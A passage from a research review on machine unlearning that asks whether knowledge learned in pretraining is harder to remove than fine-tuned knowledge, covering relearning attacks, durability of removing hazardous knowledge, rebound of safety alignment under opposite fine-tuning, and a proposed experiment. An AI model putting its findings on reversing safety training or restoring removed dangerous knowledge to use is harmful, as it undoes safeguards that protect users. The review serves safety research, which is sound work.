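| Other complying phrase, target, refusal | Superficial |
| Refusal, other complying phrase, target | Superficial |
| Other complying phrase, refusal, target | Superficial |

In the two orders with deep forgetting, both complying phrases became less likely than the refusal, while in the other four, only the target phrase's likelihood fell. The difference appeared after about five passes through the forget set and was clear after ten.

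Forgetting was deep exactly when the target phrase came first. This pattern is suggestive, but six orders are too few to establish it. If chance alone determined which two of the six orders produced deep forgetting, the target would have the same position in both one time in five. A dataset of 40 requests with stock phrases is also far less varied than the ways a model can express dangerous knowledge.

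Whether deep or superficial forgetting is better depends on the goal. Someone who wants the model to stop complying would prefer deep forgetting. But the forget set contained only the target phrase, and the model learned the other complying phrase from data it was supposed to retain. A model retrained without the target phrase would probably still use the other one, so by the standard of retrain equivalence, superficial forgetting is closer to the right result and deep forgetting removes too much. Triantafillou and colleagues draw this distinction between untraining a set of examples and unlearning a behaviour.

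Depth also differs from durability, which the experiment did not test.

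## Knowledge from pretraining compared with knowledge from fine-tuning

If early material is harder to remove durably, the difference should be clearest between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge. Several experiments have compared the two, and in most of them pretrained knowledge was harder to remove. But pretrained facts differ from fine-tuned ones in more than age. The model has usually seen them more often, in more kinds of text and alongside more related facts, and most of the experiments vary all of these along with age.

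### The retraining test

Deeb and Roger ran their retraining test on knowledge from both pretraining and fine-tuning in Llama 3 8B. They made the model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Three of their four datasets covered pretrained knowledge: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions related to weapons and cyber-attacks. The fourth consisted of random birth years for invented people, which the model had to learn through fine-tuning before it could unlearn them.

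In each test they retrained on 628 questions and tested on another 157. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by blocking one format. They compared three methods:

- Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's internal activity on the forget text and keeps it stable on the retained text.
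- The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

The researchers adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by at most 5 per cent. After retraining, the models recovered at least 88 per cent of their original accuracy on pretrained facts with all three methods. On the invented birthdays, they recovered less than 35 per cent with gradient difference and wrong answers, but a high percentage with RMU.

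A recovery rate of 35 per cent is close to complete removal. The questions had four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent, and a model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining. If the fine-tuned model gets nearly every birthday right, complete removal would therefore give a recovery rate of about 31 per cent. Guessing gives a higher recovery rate when the original model knows the facts less well. If the original model scores 68 per cent, guessing gives a rate of 37 per cent, and a rate of 88 per cent means that retraining recovered about 81 per cent of the original advantage over guessing.

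High recovery is also stronger evidence than low recovery, because facts that don't return may be hidden where this retraining cannot reach them. To check for this, Deeb and Roger deliberately hid birthdays in a model. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 per cent right. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays, which reduced accuracy on them to 35 per cent. Retraining on other birthdays raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83 per cent. The test can therefore detect hidden fine-tuned facts, at least in this artificial case.

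The main weakness is that the fine-tuned result rests on one dataset, the random birthdays of invented people. These have almost no connection to anything else the model has learned, so a fine-tuned fact about a real company might behave differently. The retain sets also differed, with exam questions used for the birthdays and web text for the event years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they leave the question to future work.

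The form of the questions could also matter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that retraining restored unlearned facts when the new sentences had the same form but concerned different people or things, but not when they covered the same subjects in another form. This may explain why retraining on one set of event years restores the others. But it doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of knowledge, because the birthday questions also shared a form and retraining did not restore most of the birthdays.

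### What unlearning damages

The recovery rates may be high because the methods damaged something more general than the facts. Sondej and Yang (2025) give an example in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. A model can become less likely to say "Paris" after "The capital of France is" by forgetting the fact or by forgetting what "capital" means. They estimated that unlearning this sentence in a small Llama model weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as much as it weakened the original. If the model is then retrained on other capitals, it relearns what facts about capitals have in common, and "Paris" returns as well.

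To test this, they did 50 unlearning runs on questions about dangerous knowledge and retrained the model after each. In every run they recorded the accuracy when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 per cent. Retraining reversed much of the forgetting that happened after that point, but none that happened before it. They chose the 0.1 per cent threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which this pattern held, so it may not carry over to other models. They argue that Deeb and Roger found near-zero durability because those experiments allowed far more damage to the model.

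Their own method, CIR, is designed to avoid the damage. It records the model's internal activity and gradients on the forget texts, finds the directions that many of the texts share, and removes those directions before calculating each change to the weights. What remains should be specific to the unwanted facts. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a second filter, minor component unlearning (MCU), which also removes the shared directions from the loss. They applied the retraining test to the same event years, using Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, "MLP breaking" is a method from Sondej and Yang that disrupts the layers thought to store most factual knowledge.

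| Method | Event years after unlearning | Event years after retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| MLP breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

With the last method, accuracy after retraining was only about 6 points above guessing, and the model lost little general knowledge. Pretrained facts can therefore be removed durably, and the 88 per cent figure reflects the methods of 2024 more than a permanent property of pretrained knowledge.

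The table also complicates the explanation based on damage, because what a method damages seems to matter more than how much. RMU did about the same harm to general knowledge with CIR as without it. With CIR, the loss on ordinary text still rose by 10 per cent, a hundred times the threshold that Sondej and Yang found, yet most of the forgetting lasted.

Xiao and colleagues offer a formula for this. They split the model's activity on the forget text into components and ranked them by variance, which measures how much the activity varies along each one. Ordinary unlearning mainly changed the few largest components, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. According to their approximate theory, the share of a change that retraining reverses is

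1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the component's variance, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90 per cent of the change in one component, it reverses about 21 per cent in a component with a tenth of the variance and 2 per cent in one with a hundredth. In linear networks, too, the strongest modes return fastest. But these components are patterns that many texts share, not single facts, and the theory assumes that the network behaves almost linearly during retraining.

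To check that the largest components were responsible, they compared filtering those out with filtering out the same number of middle-ranked or random ones. On questions about cyber-attacks, accuracy after retraining was 31.6 per cent with the largest components filtered out, 36.9 per cent with the middle-ranked ones and 37.6 per cent with random ones.

Other work shows that the durability of a removal also depends on the method. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained a new model with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned one. The copy behaved the same but relearned the removed skills, such as Korean or multiplication, much more slowly, which suggests that the old weights still held traces of them. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares two kinds of optimizer on the same forget set. Less of the removed text came back after retraining when the optimizer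 treated each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting them one by one, whichever unlearning objective the researchers used. The forget set's age was the same in each comparison, so it can't explain these differences.

### Real and invented people and landmarks

Two studies compared knowledge from pretraining and fine-tuning more directly, using models that take both images and text. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) matched real people and landmarks with invented ones. The models knew the real subjects from pretraining and learned the invented ones, 40 people and 40 landmarks, through fine-tuning. The researchers then applied NPO with identical settings to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and tested both models on pictures that had not been used for unlearning.

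In both models, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first of eight passes through the forget set, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The comparison appears as curves without exact values. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods hardly removed anything and others ruined the model.

This seems to contradict the recency effect, since the knowledge learned last disappeared first. But Yu and colleagues moved the same refusals between positions, while Chew and colleagues compared different facts, which the models had been trained on different numbers of times. The two sets of subjects are of the same kind, but a famous landmark may have appeared in thousands of the pictures and articles a model was trained on. Chew and colleagues also used LoRA both to teach the invented subjects and to unlearn, and they note that training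 all the weights might give different results.

For the real subjects, gradient difference, the best method overall for LLaVA, cut the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures from 74.9 to 4.3 per cent for the subjects it was meant to forget, but also from 72.3 to 48.5 per cent for those it was meant to keep. RMU cut Qwen's accuracy on the forget subjects from 88.8 to 2.5 per cent when the question came with a picture, but only from 86.3 to 83.9 per cent when it gave the name in words. RMU had removed the link between the picture and the subject, but left Qwen's knowledge about the subject in place.

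Chew and colleagues also try to prove that pretrained knowledge is costlier to remove. Let γ be the drop in knowledge that counts as forgetting, and K the most that this knowledge can change when the weights move by one unit. The weights must then move by at least γ/K. If other abilities fall off quadratically at rate μ as the weights move, and could at first improve at a rate of at most ε₀, the loss of other abilities is at least

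μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K.

With γ = 1, K = 2, μ = 4 and ε₀ = 0.2, the loss is at least 0.4. For fine-tuned knowledge, the minimum loss is zero, because one can restore the weights from before fine-tuning.

This proof doesn't settle much. The quadratic term depends on the assumption that the pretrained knowledge is entangled with other abilities, which is the main point in dispute, and the paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. Restoring the old weights also erases everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. The proof leaves out this loss because it compares the result only with the model before fine-tuning.

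The other study found an even larger contrast, in how much unlearning damaged the model's other abilities. In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) made LLaVA-1.5-13B unlearn either 50 of the 100 invented people it had been fine-tuned on or 20 celebrities it had learned about in pretraining. They tried gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and NPO. Unlearning the invented people reduced general ability with images by at most about 10 per cent, while unlearning the celebrities reduced it by over 90 per cent.

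The two groups differed in size and perhaps in procedure, since the researchers mention using LoRA for the invented people but not for the celebrities. Details such as which weights are changed can make a large difference to the damage. In another of their comparisons, gradient ascent lowered the general score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it changed both the language model and the part connecting it to the image system, but to 48.8 when it changed only the language model. Both studies support the view that current methods work less well on pretrained knowledge, but neither included retraining the models afterwards to test whether the removal lasted.

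### Introducing safety data during pretraining

Developers can't easily delay a model's exposure to a fact that appears all over the web, but they can choose when to add safety data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some versions, a special tag marking harmful text. The researchers added these data at the start, after 20 per cent of pretraining or after 60 per cent. Until then, each model trained only on text judged safe, and a further model trained on such text throughout.

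They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics for one epoch and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. This tests passive forgetting of safety behaviour.

The best starting point depended on how the model chose its words. In ordinary sampling, the model picks each token at random from its ten most likely candidates, weighted by probability. The researchers conclude that, with this method, starting after about 20 per cent gave the safest models after fine-tuning, although the caption to their results describes starting at 0 per cent as equally safe. They also tested a safety-aware search, which develops ten possible responses in parallel and drops the half most likely to continue with the harmful-text tag. Starting at 0 per cent was best with this search, perhaps because longer training strengthens the link between the tag and harmful text. When the tags were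 used, an earlier start also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity.

An earlier start also means more safety data. The interventions were part of the mix for all 600 billion tokens when they started at 0 per cent, for 480 billion when they started at 20 per cent and for 240 billion when they started at 60 per cent. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model, so timing must matter too. Their argument is partly convincing, because if only quantity mattered, starting at 0 per cent would work best under both methods. But the benefit of more data could also level off, which would leave small differences between the two earlier starts.

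Every version that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore varies when the data begin, but doesn't compare safety data given only early with the same amount given only late. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence about a late start. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models scored better on alignment tests after training on more positive text about AI, and most of the benefit appeared even when that text came only in the last 10 per cent of base training. This makes a very early start look less important for good behaviour, although a model can behave well without that behaviour being hard to remove later.

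### Drift back to pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and compare it to springs joined end to end. A force stretches a soft spring more than a stiff one, and in their theory a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring. Training the model on a little new data changes its fit to each old dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

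This theorem treats the model as compressing all its data together, so its prediction would be the same if the safety data had come first. Ji and colleagues say the theorem's main limitation is that it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data.

Their experiments test two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving back towards the base model is easier than moving away from it. They saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the answers of an earlier or later copy. The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, although in one case the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. However, the two directions use different answers as training data, so the backward loss may have been lower because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

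The second prediction, rebound, is that more thoroughly aligned models revert faster. Models were first trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Those given more examples in the first stage started with higher scores, fell faster and levelled off lower than the others. A higher starting point would explain a longer fall but not a lower end. The initial fall was also faster in larger models, and in a small model that had been trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

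These experiments trained the models on opposite examples, so they show how easily someone can reverse a behaviour. They don't show that models drift back during unrelated training. *Alignment Pretraining* nevertheless presents elasticity as a reason to start alignment in pretraining. If the quantity of data is what matters, adding more safety data later might work just as well.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without giving pretraining a special role. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

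−pA + (1 − p)B,

where p is the probability that the model will give an aligned response. A and B measure how concentrated its choice of the next token is in aligned and non-aligned responses. Each is a sum of squared probabilities, which equals 1 if there is only one choice and 0.1 if there are ten equally likely ones. (The full equation also includes the pull of the new training data.)

If a model refuses harmful requests 90 per cent of the time, always in the same words, and has ten ways of complying, the force is −0.89, a strong push towards complying. If it has ten ways of refusing as well, the force is only −0.08. If a model instead complies 90 per cent of the time, always in the same words, and has ten ways of refusing, the force is +0.89, towards refusing. A return to pretrained behaviour would then be one case of a general tendency to move away from behaviours that take few forms.

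In their safety experiments, models fine-tuned on less varied data rebounded more strongly, as the theory predicts. They also found that a model that had lost its alignment regained it faster than it had first acquired it, so the later training had not completely erased it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) keeps the explanation based on data volume but adds that some new examples do more harm than others. It attributes reversion mainly to examples with large gradients, whose targets differ most from what the aligned model would predict.

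### Earliness, quantity, variety and overlap

None of these experiments isolates the effect of learning a fact early. Researchers could do so by inserting invented facts at different points in pretraining, with the same wordings and number of repetitions, and then applying the retraining test. The best evidence so far suggests that learning a fact early doesn't make it permanent. The model had learned the event years equally early whichever method Xiao and colleagues used, yet accuracy after retraining ranged from 31 to 64 per cent across methods.

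An explanation based on the quantity of data fits the spring theory and the faster rebound after longer pretraining, and frequency may predict removability on its own. But more data can't make a fact harder to remove simply by making the model more accurate on it. Llama 3.1 got 68 per cent of the event years right, while the model in Deeb and Roger's layer-freezing experiment learned 98 per cent of the invented birthdays. Yet in their main experiment, two of the three methods removed the birthdays durably and none removed the event years.

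Variety could matter because a forget set covers only some of the forms in which a model knows a fact. When Sondej and Yang unlearned the English sentence about Paris, the effect on the same sentence was 54 per cent as strong in German, 48 per cent in Spanish, 16 per cent in Russian and 4 per cent in Portuguese. A model that learned a fact from many languages and contexts may therefore keep versions that unlearning barely affected. Fine-tuning usually presents a fact in only a few forms, and the forget set often repeats them. To test variety separately, researchers could fine-tune a model on an invented fact in either one wording or hundreds, showing the fact equally often in both cases.

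Overlap with other knowledge is the best-supported explanation, because researchers have changed how unlearning treats it while keeping the facts the same. When CIR filtered out the directions that many texts share, forgetting became much more durable for facts learned in pretraining. Overlap may also explain why the isolated birthdays were easier to remove, though nobody has tested fine-tuned facts that are closely tied to what a model already knows. The evidence is weaker for behaviours such as refusing. Sondej and Yang's filter relies on unwanted knowledge being rare in the text. They warn that tendencies such as deceptiveness may use common features, so filtering out shared directions could also exclude the behaviour that unlearning is meant to remove.

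## Other predictors of removability

Several other properties of a behaviour or its training data could explain an apparent link between when a model learned the behaviour and how hard it is to remove.

### Frequency

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) varied frequency deliberately. They wrote 10,000 invented biographies, with details such as each person's birthday, university and employer, and trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 on them from scratch. About a sixth of the people appeared in ten times as many biographies as everyone else. The models were also trained to answer questions about half of the people. By the end of training, they could answer questions about the other half with around 80 per cent accuracy, whether the person was frequent or rare.

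The researchers then made the models unlearn the answers for either the frequent or the rare people. After gradient ascent, the smallest model scored below 20 per cent on questions about employers in both groups. But when it was given the start of a biography to complete, it scored about 20 points higher for the frequent people than for the rare ones. Larger models kept even more of the biographies while failing the questions.

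Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often a subject and its answer, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together in that text, then compared groups of facts whose typical counts differed at least a hundredfold. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot more of the rare facts. Even when it stopped producing a frequent answer, it still rated that answer as true with almost the same confidence as before.

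Frequency probably also affects the order of learning, since the GPT-2 models learned to answer questions about the frequent people sooner. Frequency could therefore make early knowledge seem hard to remove. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the extra biographies used new wordings, so the frequent people also appeared in more varied text. The models had probably also seen the frequent people more recently when training ended.

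### Memorisation

A network can predict the labels of some pictures only if it has trained on them. A picture's memorisation score is the probability that a network trained on all the data predicts the picture's label, minus the same probability for a network trained without that picture. For a picture of a cat labelled "truck", these probabilities might be 100 and 2 per cent, which gives a score of 0.98. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the score is close to zero.

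Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, used this score to choose forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They compared each unlearned network with one retrained without the forget set, on three groups of pictures: the forget set, the retain set and new test pictures. For each group, they subtracted the difference in accuracy from 1, then multiplied the three results to get a match score. A score of 1 means the networks were equally accurate on all three groups.

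| | Least memorised | Middle | Most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match score with no unlearning | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Match score after fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Match score after training on random labels | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Retrained network's accuracy on the forget set | 99.7% | 73.6% | 23.4% |
| Accuracy on the forget set after fine-tuning | 99.2% | 82.9% | 45.8% |

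Zhao and colleagues conclude that most methods find memorised pictures harder to unlearn. But the match score falls most steeply with memorisation when no unlearning is done, so the initial distance from the retrained network accounts for much of this difficulty. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.53 for the most memorised pictures and lowered it by 0.06 for the least memorised.

A network retrained without the least memorised pictures would still recognise them, because it can learn the same thing from the retained pictures. Matching the retrained network therefore requires no change to the original, but these pictures are the hardest to remove if the goal is to stop the original from recognising them.

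Memorisation is closely related to learning speed. To approximate the memorisation score with less compute, Zhao and colleagues averaged the network's probability for the correct label over all training epochs. This average is high for pictures that the network learns early. Its rank correlation with memorisation was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, so networks tend to learn the least memorised pictures first.

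A record of learning speed could therefore help someone choose an unlearning method. In a test with a mixed forget set, Zhao and colleagues left the least memorised third alone, fine-tuned to remove the middle third, and used a version of random labelling on the most memorised third. The match score was 0.97, compared with 0.85 for the best single method applied to the whole set. When they used one method on the three groups in turn, sorting the pictures by the easily computed average worked about as well as sorting them by memorisation.

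### Entanglement

Zhao and colleagues also measured how thoroughly the forget and retain sets mix in the network's internal representation. Their entanglement score is

(V_R + V_S) / ½(d_R² + d_S²),

where V_R and V_S measure how widely the pictures in the retain set R and the forget set S are scattered, and d_R and d_S are the distances from each set's average to the average of all the pictures. If the scatter stays the same and both distances halve, the score quadruples.

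Three forget sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,080 and 1,610. As entanglement increased, the match score after gradient ascent fell from 0.93 to 0.89 and then 0.77. With random labels, it fell from 0.77 to 0.44, perhaps because forcing a wrong label on one picture also changes how the model labels similar retained pictures.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The match score also fell without unlearning, from 0.94 to 0.76. Average memorisation rose from 0.08 in the least entangled set to 0.39 in the most entangled one, so the two properties changed together. The set of least memorised pictures from the other experiment had an entanglement score of about 21,000, thirteen times that of the "highly entangled" set, yet it was easy by the same measure, so the entanglement score can't predict difficulty by itself. Wybitul and colleagues varied overlap deliberately, so their experiment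 is better evidence that overlap matters.

Features that a network learns early are probably useful for many examples, so they would overlap more with what it learns later. Zhao and colleagues did not compare entanglement with learning speed, so their results don't show how strongly the two are related.

### Coherence between gradients

Two examples can also interfere with each other because training on them changes the weights in similar ways. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) calls this coherence and measures it by the size of Hᵢ^½ Hⱼ^½, where the matrix Hᵢ describes how the loss on example i curves around the trained weights. In the simplest case, where each loss curves by one unit in a single direction, the coherence is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.

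Their theory treats gradient difference (ascent on the forget set combined with training on the retain set) as an escape from an optimum. If small disturbances to the weights die out, the model stays where it was and unlearning fails. Chang and Khanna proved that the disturbances grow if the curvature λ, averaged over the two sets with suitable weights, is at least

√2 · σ / (η[(1 − α)n_f√(n_r/B − 1) + αn_r√(n_f/B − 1)]).

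Here σ is the overall coherence, η the learning rate, α the weight on forgetting, B the batch size, and n_r and n_f the sizes of the retain and forget sets. With 50 examples in each set, batches of 5, a learning rate of 1 and α = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.0094σ. A model with λ = 2 escapes if σ is below about 210. If all the examples were perfectly aligned, σ would be 2,500, which is too high for this condition to predict an escape.

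Chang and Khanna conclude that memorisation makes forgetting easier because the peculiarities of different examples have little in common. Their proof for a two-layer network compares upper bounds on coherence for noisy and clean data. These bounds differ by at most a factor of two and leave out constant factors, so they can't establish whether noisy or clean data has higher coherence.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the conclusion. Chang and Khanna added random noise to the images, which forced networks to memorise more. After 450 unlearning steps, the loss on the forget set averaged 2.5 with the least noise and 5.6 with the most, although it varied widely between runs. This loss doesn't measure how much unlearning damaged the networks' other abilities.

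This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' results, but the two studies measure different things. A model's output on a highly memorised picture can be far from what a retrained model would give and still change quickly. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent left accuracy at 99 per cent on the least memorised pictures and 85 per cent on the most memorised.

Coherence, the alignment of gradients across examples, could link early learning to slow unlearning. Linear networks first learn the patterns that many examples share, and shared patterns produce aligned gradients. If other networks do the same, what they learn early might be slow to unlearn by gradient ascent because it is coherent, rather than because they learned it early.

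### Learnability and forgettability

Pan, Ying and colleagues, in *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, compared learning and unlearning for individual examples. They define an example's learnability as

ℓ = −(1/T) · Σ gₜ · g₀,

where g₀ is the example's gradient at the start of training, gₜ is its gradient at step t, and T is the number of steps. If the network learns the example at once, the later gradients are near zero and so is ℓ. If the network never learns it, the gradient keeps pointing the same way and ℓ is strongly negative.

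An example's forgettability, φ, is the inverse of how far the final weights would move if the example were absent from the training data. If removing one example moves the weights by 0.1 and removing another moves them by 0.01, their forgettabilities are 10 and 100. The second example is easier to remove because it had less influence on the weights.

The experiments used images and film reviews, and measured removal by the number of unlearning steps each example needed. Over 60 runs, the rank correlations between learning speed and this number were mostly weak, at about 0.2 or less in either direction. A correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking explains only about 4 per cent of the variation in the other, so learning speed was a poor guide to the number of unlearning steps for these datasets.

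Pan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the examples easiest to fit are often the hardest to delete. They suggest that easily learned examples create sharp curvature in the loss early in training, which makes them hard to undo. But they report a correlation of −0.42 between learnability and curvature, so sharp curvature tended to go with examples that were hard to learn. A second explanation, which links difficult removal to long changes in an example's internal representation, has the same problem, because the network learned the examples with long changes slowly.

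The paper also uses "forgettability" (φ) in two opposite senses. By the formal definition, examples with a high φ are easy to remove, but the discussion of curvature treats them as "hard to forget". The correlation between φ and curvature is +0.57. In the formal sense, examples with sharp curvature are therefore easy to remove, which contradicts the proposed mechanism. In the other sense, they are hard both to learn and to remove, which contradicts the conclusion about easily learned examples.

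Their training method, Dual-Aware Training, adds two penalties to the loss. One makes the examples' influence on the final weights more equal, and the other makes the distribution of learnability match that of forgettability. The confusion also affects the second penalty, which by the formal definition would give easily learned examples *more* influence and so make them harder to remove.

The method still worked well in their tests. On CIFAR-10, it cut unlearning time from 3.8 to 1.0 seconds, while accuracy stayed at about 93 per cent and training took 8 per cent longer. The accompanying theorem doesn't explain this convincingly. It predicts that differences in influence will disappear during ordinary training, when both penalties are zero, but in the experiment they levelled off. The tests suggest that developers can make examples easier to remove without changing the order of the training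 data.

### Unlearning after grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data but does poorly on new examples, then improves greatly on them after much more training. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) tested whether this change also makes unlearning more selective.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and saved one checkpoint at the usual stopping point and another after grokking, typically around step 500,000. The forget set was 15 or 50 per cent of the pictures in two classes. Before unlearning, the early ResNet correctly labelled 86 per cent of the smaller forget set, 79 per cent of the retain set and 74 per cent of the test pictures. The late one reached 100, 100 and 81 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method removed. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights that matter most for the forget set, and SCRUB trains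 the network to imitate its old answers only on the retain set.

| Method | Early network: forget set | Early network: retain set | Late network: forget set | Late network: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.8 | 4.0 | 29.1 | 19.0 |
| Ascent plus training on the retain set | 29.0 | 17.4 | 52.9 | 15.7 |
| Fisher forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 19.6 | 0.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20.5 | 10.3 |

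All four methods removed more from the late network, and Fisher forgetting became far more selective. Plain gradient ascent did not become more selective, at least on the retained training pictures, where its damage rose from 4 to 19 points. Its damage to test accuracy fell from 4 points to less than 1, so the late network mostly lost its memory of particular retained pictures and kept its general ability.

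Liang and Li attribute the improvement to a change in how the network represents the forget and retain sets. The cosine similarity between the two sets' gradients fell from 0.999 in the early ResNet to 0.426 in the late one, so raising the loss on one set interfered less with the other. This fits the idea that overlap determines collateral damage. But the early network had not yet fitted its training data, so the comparison doesn't separate grokking from other effects of longer training. A checkpoint with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy would be a better baseline.

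The CIFAR-10 experiment is about when training stops. Both networks trained on the forget and retain pictures together, so the results don't show whether a behaviour learned first is easier to remove than one learned later.

A second experiment, by Liang and Li, comes closer to that question. They trained Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, for 100 epochs on questions and answers about fictional authors. They then compared answers whose loss hardly changed after epoch 20 with answers whose loss fell substantially after that. They call the first group "locally grokked", which here means only that the model had learned those answers early.

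Unlearning removed the early answers more thoroughly. Extraction strength measures how easily someone can get the model to reproduce an answer. With 50 answers to unlearn, gradient ascent reduced it from 0.60 to 0.34 for the early group and to 0.52 for the late group. The early group had the lower score in all 24 combinations of method and number of answers to unlearn, although two sets of figures are identical and may include a copying error.

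This is the opposite of what Krishnan and colleagues' results would suggest if early learning itself made knowledge hard to remove. Here the model saw each question equally often, and the two groups did not differ significantly in final loss. In a linear network, gradient ascent also removes the first-learned mode first if all modes are equally close to full strength. But the two groups were defined by how quickly the model learned each answer, so the early answers may also have been more predictable or shared less with the retained ones.

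### An experiment that would isolate order

To separate order from these other variables, researchers could teach a model interchangeable behaviours and randomly assign each one a place in training. For example, they could invent 48 codebooks, each pairing 40 made-up words with randomly chosen English meanings. Learning some of a codebook's words would not help the model predict the meanings of the rest.

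| What varies | Settings | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stage order | All examples in the first, middle or last third of training | Number and variety of examples |
| Frequency | 20 or 200 examples of each word | The same 20 wordings |
| Dependence | Later puzzles do or don't require the code | Total number of times each word appears |

These settings give twelve combinations, with four codebooks in each. Over twelve training runs, every codebook could be in each combination once, so differences between codebooks would cancel out. The effect of dependence is harder to isolate, because a puzzle written in a code also gives the model practice with that code's words. The codebooks that no puzzle requires should therefore appear just as often in other sentences at the same point in training.

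To separate stage order from the time since the model was last trained on a codebook, researchers could test every codebook after the same delay, such as 10,000 steps of unrelated text. They would test the early codebooks on a mid-run checkpoint and train the final model further before testing the late ones.

Testing acquisition order requires a different design. Researchers could keep the data mix fixed and move 10 of a word's 200 examples from the middle of training to the beginning. The model might then learn the word earlier, without any change to the word's frequency or the end of training. Frequent checkpoints would show whether the model did learn it earlier.

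The model should also be equally confident about each codebook before removal begins. Extra training on the weaker codebooks would raise its confidence, but it would also make their training more recent. It would be better to teach more words than necessary and compare those that the model already recalls with nearly the same probability, say 95 to 97 per cent. Since this selection could favour unusual words, researchers should also report the results for all words.

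Each of the four tests of removability would start from a fresh copy of the weights:

- **Passive forgetting:** count the steps of training on unrelated text until the model has lost half of the words.
- **Unlearning steps:** count the gradient ascent steps until the log-odds of the right meanings have fallen by 5, using both plain gradient descent and Adam.
- **Collateral damage:** at that same level of forgetting, measure the loss of other codebooks, the puzzles and ordinary language.
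- **Durability:** apply Deeb and Roger's retraining test to the two halves of an unlearned codebook, and compare the result with a model that never saw the codebook.

The unlearning procedure should present the forget examples in a similar order each time, because the order may affect the kind of solution it reaches. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked for paths between the weights of unlearned models along which forgetting stayed equally good. The largest drop in forgetting quality along a path averaged 3.0 points when the two models differed only in their random seeds, but 8.8 when one of them had unlearned the examples in a planned order.

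If last in, first out holds for stage order, late codebooks should fade sooner under unrelated training after equal delays. If the recency effect depends on position alone, late codebooks should take more gradient ascent steps to unlearn, even when confidence is equal. The sceptical view predicts no difference in either test. If teaching a codebook last added only 5 per cent to the number of unlearning steps, while a tenfold increase in frequency doubled it, developers would learn much more from counting examples than from recording their order.

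## Using training records to remove one stage

A developer who saved a model's weights before and after a training stage can subtract the difference from the finished model's weights. This works only if the stage's effect has stayed separate from what the model learned afterwards.

### Subtracting a stage's change

Let θ₀ be the weights just before the stage, θ₁ the weights just after it, and θ the final weights. Weight subtraction gives

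θ_new = θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀),

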